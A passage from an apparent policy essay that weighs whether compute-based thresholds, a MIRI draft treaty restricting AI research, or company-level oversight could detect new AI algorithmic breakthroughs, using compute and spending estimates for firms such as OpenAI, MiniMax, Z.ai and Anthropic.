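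AlphaZero also supports Greenblatt's view. He estimates that it took 30 to 300 times more compute to get from the level of a skilled human Go player to far beyond the best one. A new method might likewise spend some time in the human range while developers scaled it up. He imagines an early version that is a thousand times less efficient than the brain. By the commenter's figure for the compute in a human lifetime, that version would need about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in force. If it were only ten times less efficient, it would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cross none of them. So the value of compute thresholds in this scenario depends heavily on how inefficient the first useful version is.

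Another commenter supported Greenblatt by arguing that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine many separate innovations, perhaps 20. Researchers who had found only some of them might have a weaker or very expensive AI. Someone else replied that although engineers developed the steam engine gradually, a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

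Byrnes accepts that early versions will be worse. He says they won't do anything that existing AI can't do until the method is nearly complete, so few people will notice them or pay to scale them up. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's AlphaGo, which were respectable players until a new method overtook them. Greenblatt answers that this comparison instead suggests that language models will automate a lot of human work first, and that the new method will then take a year or two and vast amounts of compute to surpass the best people.

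The exchange led Byrnes to look at how language models had improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size and data. He relies partly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose small-scale experiments accounted for less than tenfold of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

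As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. It costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, the learning algorithm for 5, and tuning to the hardware for 2.5. He takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the best version of a method fairly quickly. If the same were true of the next paradigm, the inefficient stage that Greenblatt expects would be short.

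Byrnes calls this weak evidence and says he has no experience training language models. The history of language models also partly supports Greenblatt. Even if researchers found most of the algorithmic improvements early, the most capable models still came from very large training runs.

Regulators who watch large runs could have more than a year to respond if Greenblatt is right, and Hooker's tests would help them judge what they had found. If Byrnes is right, no indicator based on large runs would help. Hooker's index might not help either, because a system could become superhuman before anyone released it or thought it worth testing. Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to make brain-like AI safe while it still seems irrelevant. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that the idea isn't worth discussing. Some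 people who worry about new methods that need little compute want governments to try.

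## The view that small-scale research must be restricted too

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would restrict AI research as well as large training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They think AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, which could end in human extinction. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers solve this problem. The authors acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

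Much of the draft concerns chips and training runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on training "a solid start" but warns that better algorithms and hardware would keep reducing the resources needed to train a dangerous model. The draft therefore also bans some research, however little computing it uses.

### Limits on training runs and clusters

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and can do smaller ones freely. They may keep running their existing models, but may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train one further.

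The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above it, including DeepSeek V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a low figure to leave a margin for error. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also starts from "fundamental uncertainty" about how much compute a dangerous model would need.

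To get approval, a developer would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data, with an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The run could use only techniques on an official list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The authorities would learn far more than they do from an EU notification, because they could see a new method in the code, and they could also refuse it.

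Countries would also have to keep every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues assume the chips use an eight-bit number format, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in sixteen-bit, and run at half their peak speed. At that rate, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second.

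| Task | Compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| All the experiments in the transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 42 minutes |
| Reaching the level that needs approval | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days |
| Training a human-level AI, by Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | 15 days |
| Reaching the banned level | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |

The cluster limit makes it fairly hard to reach the banned level on undeclared chips, since training one model would take two years. But it wouldn't prevent a first demonstration. A team could repeat all the transformer experiments in under an hour on unmonitored chips, and would stay within the training limits. If Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, the same team could train a human-level AI in about two weeks. That run would need approval, but the authorities couldn't easily tell that the team hadn't asked for it.

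Even the limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce. The draft gives countries 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, but the timetable in its appendix doesn't reach clusters of 16 H100s until the second year.

### Limits in other proposed treaties

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Some of the proposals limit hardware capacity as well as training compute.

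| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Capacity banned above | Capacity licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

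At sixteen-bit speeds, 10^17 FLOP/s is about 100 H100s and 10^18 is about 1,000, so Scher and colleagues would monitor much smaller clusters than anyone else. They would also ban training at a thousandth of the level that Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre would. But their lowest figure, 10^22 FLOP, is still 250 times the compute used in the transformer experiments, so none of these training limits would have revealed those experiments.

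At least one other treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, seems to have been written with this in mind. It defines "algorithmic improvement" to include new architectures and techniques that reduce the computing, data or time that AI needs.

### Why limits on training would not hold

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research too. One is that algorithms steadily improve. They estimate from the past results of language models that this cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24, and one that takes 10^24 today will take 10^22, which 16 H100s can perform in a week.

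To keep the same level of assurance, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster size to a third each year as well. The limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it. Eventually home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try to monitor those, and doubt that anyone could.

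Their second worry is a sudden jump in progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to around two years of average progress. Governments can see steady progress coming and adjust their limits, but a jump might come with little warning. The draft's limits would still work after a jump of that size, but narrowly, since a model that used to take 10^25 FLOP would still take 1.4 × 10^24, just above the ban threshold. The limits would fail only after a much larger jump, or several in quick succession.

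Finally, someone might make a different kind of AI work. Scher and colleagues think alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less computing, in which case limits on training would do little. They support this only briefly, pointing out that today's models need far more data than people do to learn the same things, so better algorithms must be possible. Byrnes's argument from the brain is much more developed.

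Steady progress is a weaker reason for a research ban than the other two. Governments could respond to it by lowering the threshold, as Heim and Koessler suggest, and they would have some years before the limits became impossibly strict. They would have much less time if progress is as fast as the highest estimates, because at 60-fold a year, compute requirements fall a hundredfold in about 13 months.

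### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, has since listed 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four of them reversible, including AI companies' political influence and countries' refusal to accept inspections. He thinks six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and the failure of restrictions on research.

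Barnett rates the remaining five as almost impossible to reverse. Two are continued algorithmic progress and the arrival of new paradigms, which he says include models that do better when given more computing power to answer a question. The other three are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can keep itself running without people.

Barnett's ratings matter for when to act, because a government that loses track of too many chips can try to find them again, but it can't make researchers forget a method they have read about or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model. He concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

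The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he calls the scenario of a dramatically more efficient paradigm speculative. His current recommendations are oddly mild. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few countries, develop ways to monitor chips, follow AI capabilities and talk to each other. Those steps would prepare for a future treaty, but none of them would slow algorithmic progress in the meantime.

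### What the treaty would forbid

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over unmonitored sites or otherwise get around the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

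A division of the treaty's technical body would classify this research as *controlled* or *prohibited*. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. In an emergency, the body's director could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

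Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. This distinction could be very hard to apply to a first demonstration. An official in 2017 might reasonably have classed the original transformer, a translation system, as an application. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

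The treatment of other paradigms has also changed. An earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, appeared on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the risk of extinction. It restricted all AI research outside machine learning. The later draft covers such work only if it would materially advance superintelligence. It lists brain-inspired AI as one field governments might have to add.

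The narrower wording spares a lot of harmless research. But it requires officials to recognise a promising paradigm early, and Byrnes expects the next one to look like an obscure branch of AI until shortly before it becomes dangerous. The broader wording would cover that paradigm from the start, but it would also cover every other obscure branch.

### How governments would check

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure way to report prohibited discoveries they made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and monitor where they work now. They would also place full-time auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies.

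This depends on fairly few people being involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Regularly interviewing 5,000 people seems feasible, but the next paradigm could come from someone in the larger groups, or from a neuroscientist outside all of them.

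The agreement would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. Any member country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. However, the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

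Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, goes further and lists 28 possible measures, from sting operations to software that screens a company's code for prohibited methods. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. One of the measures he values most is checking the code used in large training runs. Someone who discovered a method on a small hidden cluster would probably want to scale it up on a large one, where inspectors could see that it wasn't on the approved list.

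The treaty would thus allow two chances to catch a new method, first as a small experiment and again when it is scaled up. The second check looks far more reliable, because inspectors would know where the large clusters were and could read the code.

Automated research would make the interviews less useful. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher reported that the leading companies were trying to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work, though people were still important to the process. He expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, though he notes that monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

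### Legal and historical precedents

Scher and colleagues give precedents for each article of the draft. They say the precedents show that such measures are possible, but don't guarantee that the measures would work for AI.

The closest legal parallel is the American rule that nuclear weapons information is "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons by default, until officials decided it was safe to publish. The rule covers information that private citizens work out for themselves, so it could be a model for restricting AI methods that companies or academics discover.

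But the born-secret rule may not be constitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine described as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates the right to free speech. Unlike with the bomb, much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already in private hands, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A born-secret rule for AI would also have to begin in a field where people have published openly for decades.

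The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose or use an invention they have tried to patent. Officials have imposed hundreds of these secrecy orders on cryptography, which, like AI, is largely mathematics and software. However, the government learns of the invention only because the inventor applies for a patent. An AI researcher with a new training method can post it online or keep it within the company, so a secrecy order would often come too late or not at all.

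At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The conference shows that scientists will sometimes accept limits on their own work. But the guidelines were voluntary, and the banned experiments were easy to describe. Nobody can yet write a similar list for AI, because an experiment that leads to a breakthrough may look like hundreds of others.

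The monitoring has better precedents than the ban. Inspectors have worked full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, much as the draft's auditors would at AI companies. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. It is a good model for supporting AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a treaty, as long as governments know who they are.

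Nuclear arms control generally concerns large physical objects, and negotiators have sometimes left out what they couldn't verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty to support introducing their own limits in stages, but it is also a reason to doubt that governments would agree to ban small experiments, which are much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

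### Objections and replies

The authors agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so if only one were limited, progress would continue through the other. They hope to confine the damage to AI research, though they accept that restrictions there may have to be fairly broad.

This is a sound reply to someone who already wants to stop superintelligence, but it doesn't show that officials could judge well which research to restrict. When discussing whether researchers should register their plans in advance, Scher concedes that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to. Officials would therefore have to stop a great deal of harmless work or risk approving another breakthrough like the transformer.

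Another objection is that governments would abuse these powers. The treaty would have them track researchers, monitor computing centres and punish people for publishing. Scher warns that without safeguards some of his 28 measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, although whistleblower channels carry little such risk. The penalties could also be severe, as Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might consider extending the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

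They answer that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power. They also propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. Their argument is more convincing the more likely superintelligence seems in the near future. To someone who considers it remote, the proposal would mean accepting surveillance to prevent a danger that may not arrive.

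Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would also mean giving up some of the benefits of better AI. They would limit this loss by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The lost benefits could include progress on safety, since more capable AI might help researchers work out how to control later systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be good enough at this, or trustworthy enough, to justify the risk of building them.

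Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worries about many of the same dangers, would accept more development. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his "Plan A", under which companies would spend roughly a decade developing AI more slowly and openly. The extra time would go towards making AI safe and spreading its benefits.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* points out that anyone who puts the chance of disaster between 10% and 90% also has a lot to lose if a ban on AI development and publication makes things worse. The size of the danger therefore doesn't settle whether the ban is wise.

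### A few researchers on ordinary hardware

The authors expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. But they admit that an attempt to develop a different kind of AI "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

Other evidence suggests such a team would be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has no noticeable outside cooling. Scher considers eight H100s effectively undetectable, and many past innovations needed fewer than that.

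The treaty's ban on research would be least able to detect work on new paradigms, which are also the danger that its limits on training handle worst. The ban should work better against the steady improvement of existing methods, because much of that work happens at large companies and researchers often need big experiments to find out whether an idea still helps at scale.

A ban could still discourage work that nobody can detect. Most researchers want a legal job, investors avoid illegal projects, and a team that can't publish or recruit openly will make slower progress. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. It may also not apply to the people who matter most here, a small group that believes in its idea. Such a group might carry on despite the ban, and if its method never needed a large run, governments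 would probably hear of it only if a member came forward.

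## The view that oversight should cover the whole developer

The companies that build the most advanced AI are much easier to find than a few researchers working on ordinary hardware. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that lawmakers should regulate those companies as a whole rather than individual models. Once a company was large enough, the law could cover all of its AI development, including experiments far too small to cross a compute threshold.

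Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree with each other about how strict the rules should be. Their proposal is mainly about what the rules apply to.

### Which companies would qualify

Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research aimed at models with general abilities counts, which roughly means models that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing. They estimate that five to ten US firms build AI at the frontier.

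A spending test would cover a laboratory with rich investors and no product. The revenue tests in current state laws leave such a laboratory with lighter duties. A spending test should also stay useful for longer than a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies and their budgets to change much more slowly than the models do, and a legislator with no technical background can understand a budget more easily than a training technique.

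A bigger advantage is that officials wouldn't have to decide which computing belongs to which model. The European Commission has ruled on computing used for failed experiments and synthetic data, but Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to automate its research, and the model discovers a powerful new architecture. The developer then uses that architecture to train a second model with too little compute to cross the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether the second model counts because of where its design came from, and whether it matters how much people contributed to the discovery. The same question would come up again if the second model found another architecture. Regulators wouldn't have to answer it under a rule for companies, because one developer did all the work.

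*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a less drastic change, counting more of the work behind each model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out discarded branches. The paper warns that developers could use these exclusions to keep much of their work away from regulators. A fuller count would close that loophole, but regulators would still hear nothing until the work could be counted toward a large model.

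*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, but it also points out that company-level tests could cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. This is a serious objection to a test based on a company's total revenue, but it matters less for the Ball and Ramakrishnan version, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI research.

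Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would keep oversight focused on models but define the covered ones by their capabilities and have a federal agency update the definition. Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust capability triggers because they give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. A capability trigger would also miss most first demonstrations of breakthroughs, as Hooker's index probably would.

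A company might also try to split its research budget among subsidiaries so that none exceeded the limit. Banking and labour law already deal with this by treating firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

### What a covered company would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is much more like banking than like drug development, because AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it takes years to develop and the manufacturer rarely does anything to make it more dangerous once it is on the market. But a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

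Some risks don't come from a developer's own models. For example, a foreign government could steal a powerful new algorithm that a developer failed to guard, then use it to train its own models. Rules about models wouldn't cover the theft. This seems the best argument for overseeing the whole developer when it comes to breakthroughs, because a new method starts out as an idea, some code and a few small results.

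The possible duties range from public disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences required of nuclear plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse a particular set, though they consider some transparency rules prudent.

One of their examples would help a regulator learn about new methods. A developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its AI substantially more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. Such decisions include engaging in "some new form of training or algorithmic design". The regulator could then hear about a method when the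 developer decided to scale it up. An EU notification might arrive around the same time, but it needn't describe the method.

Even these duties would miss most first demonstrations. A small model built with a new method may have no major new capability to report, and trying an idea on a few chips is not a major decision. To learn of the method at that stage, a regulator would need companies to report promising research results, which goes beyond what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Someone would have to define "promising", and the reports would be worth stealing. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar danger in any law that described dangerous algorithms, since the description could give valuable secrets to foreign adversaries.

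A regulator in constant contact with the company might learn of a method without a formal report. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes something like this, and argues that supervisors need the power to punish, or they could become "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". Lawfare has published a design for a self-regulatory body whose rules would be legally binding on every frontier developer. Companies could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts.

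Congress is considering a bill that combines the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would impose different duties on developers depending on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill keeps a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and would require the very largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors to assess their governance and monitoring continually.

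Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mixture like this could be a sensible intermediate step. Once a developer had trained one model above the threshold, the law could cover its other activities, including small experiments. But the law would not cover a developer that stayed below the threshold, however much it spent on research.

### How much computing goes into research

The case for watching whole companies is stronger if most of their computing goes into work that the thresholds leave out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their R&D compute spending between final training runs and research. They subtracted the cost of the final training runs that produced each company's released models from its total R&D compute spending, and counted the remainder as research compute.

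| Company | Period of spending | All R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports. OpenAI had reportedly spent $3 billion on computing for training, plus $1 billion as one year's share of research spending that its accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the final runs' cost. Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

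MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for the work some months before a release. They then converted the training compute of those models into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

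Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They ran 50,000 simulations to see how much these assumptions affected the result.

The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. When Denain and Wu leave out the cost of training the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's accounts give only what it paid outside suppliers for research computing. If Z.ai also did a lot of research on its own machines, its final runs' share would be lower than 12.3%.

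The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers fix bugs, so a dollar of research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. If OpenAI's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' share of the FLOP would be about 18% instead of 9.6%, which is still a small minority. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ a lot in size and business model, and the result is similar for all of them.

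These figures also cast doubt on Kumar and Manning's assumption that 40% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026 goes into training released models. In 2024, final training runs made up only about 7% of OpenAI's total computing spending, which includes $1.8 billion for serving customers. If other developers are similar, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning forecast, and more computing will go into work that the thresholds don't count.

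Denain and Wu also conclude that if most of the cost is in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the price. A leaked method could therefore be nearly as valuable as a stolen model, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's emphasis on guarding algorithms.

### Newer figures from Anthropic

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that most of this spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

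Anthropic spent roughly $4.5 billion or more on R&D computing in six months. Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025, which it called somewhat speculative, was $4.1 billion. R&D computing includes final training runs, so the prospectus figure is an upper limit on research compute. If Anthropic divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, at least $4 billion of it went to research compute.

The prospectus also suggests why the developer might be easier to watch than its suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and uses its own software to decide which work runs on whose chips. Any one supplier would presumably see only part of Anthropic's research.

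### Many runs below the threshold

OpenAI's figures for 2024 show how much computing a threshold can leave out. If OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing, including about $500 million on final runs, about $4.5 billion went to research compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 2.25 billion hours. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 20% utilisation those hours come to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

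This total is 16 times the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and 160 times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Yet a company could divide it into 1,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP on separate models, and none of them would cross either threshold. The total is also about 40 million times the compute used for all the experiments in the transformer paper. Under more pessimistic assumptions of $3 an hour and 10% utilisation, it is still five times the three states' threshold.

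Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divided the computing. Some of it probably went into large runs for models that the company never released, and much of the rest into routine work such as generating data. A regulator with access to the whole company would have to pick out the few important experiments from thousands of others, and might raise many false alarms.

### Where the rest of the world's computing is

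Rules for the largest developers can reveal only the breakthroughs made at those developers. The computing capacity of other organisations is a rough guide to how much the rules would miss. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, that five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers combined at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows each estimate as a share of a world total of 16 million.

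| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. That total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start operating three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

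The share also depends on what counts as the developer. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their AI laboratories may use only around half of that. If the law applied to the parent companies, it would cover a little over half of the world total, although Google rents some of its chips to other firms, including Anthropic.

Many different organisations own or use the rest. Some develop smaller language models or run models that others have published. Others work on image generation, biology, robotics or the systems that recommend posts and videos. Much of this computing probably runs finished products rather than research.

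The largest developers' share of the world's computing capacity is likely to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's capacity tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them, and their capacity quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. But capacity outside the two companies would also grow more than tenfold in the first two and a half years.

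For small experiments, the amount of computing outside the five developers matters more than the share. One percent of it is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, enough for 6,000 clusters of 16. Clusters of that size are the largest that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

### Universities, start-ups and smaller developers

A $1 billion spending test would exclude nearly every university and most start-ups, and it would also have excluded MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax's total expenses were $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's were $312 million in the first six. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10^22 FLOP could train a human-level AI, the computing would cost about $56,000 at $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation. A researcher at a covered company who had an idea for doing this could leave and work on it elsewhere.

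Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could cover too little, though they are thinking of dangerous abilities spreading to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer to this problem. In their view, strict controls on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and they think oversight of the frontier companies would still be necessary.

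Company-level oversight could still catch some outside breakthroughs indirectly. If a university team publishes a method, the large developers will probably test it, and a duty to disclose major new training methods would apply when one of them decided to use it. The regulator would hear of the method later than anyone who had read the paper, but would learn that a company with a great deal of computing power took it seriously.

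A start-up that keeps its method secret is harder to catch. The sample text would cover it only in the year it planned to spend $1 billion, which could be well after it began to scale up. At $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation, a single run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million, so the start-up could cross the three states' compute threshold long before it met the spending test. A law that applied to developers meeting either test would cover this start-up sooner than one based on spending alone.

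## Whether past breakthroughs would have crossed a threshold

All four views depend partly on how much computing it takes to show that a new method works. Nobody can know this in advance for the next breakthrough, but researchers have estimated it for many earlier ones. Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, made the most systematic estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The paper covers 36 methods used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3.

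### What 36 methods cost to develop

Barnett chose methods that the developers had adopted, not just those that other researchers cited most. For each method, he estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and added up the estimates. He also recorded the hardware's capacity when the paper gave enough detail.

The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, including the ablations, which are extra versions of a model that researchers train with one part changed or removed to see whether it matters. They all ran on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

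The most compute used by any paper on the list was 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, about a 26th of the EU's threshold. That paper was on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once. The actual gap is wider, because Barnett adds up the compute for all the models in a paper, while the laws count each model separately.

Barnett's main question was what would happen if governments capped the computing that researchers could use. The counts below come from his list.

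| Cap on all the experiments for one method | Methods still possible, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP (training compute of GPT-2) | 19 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
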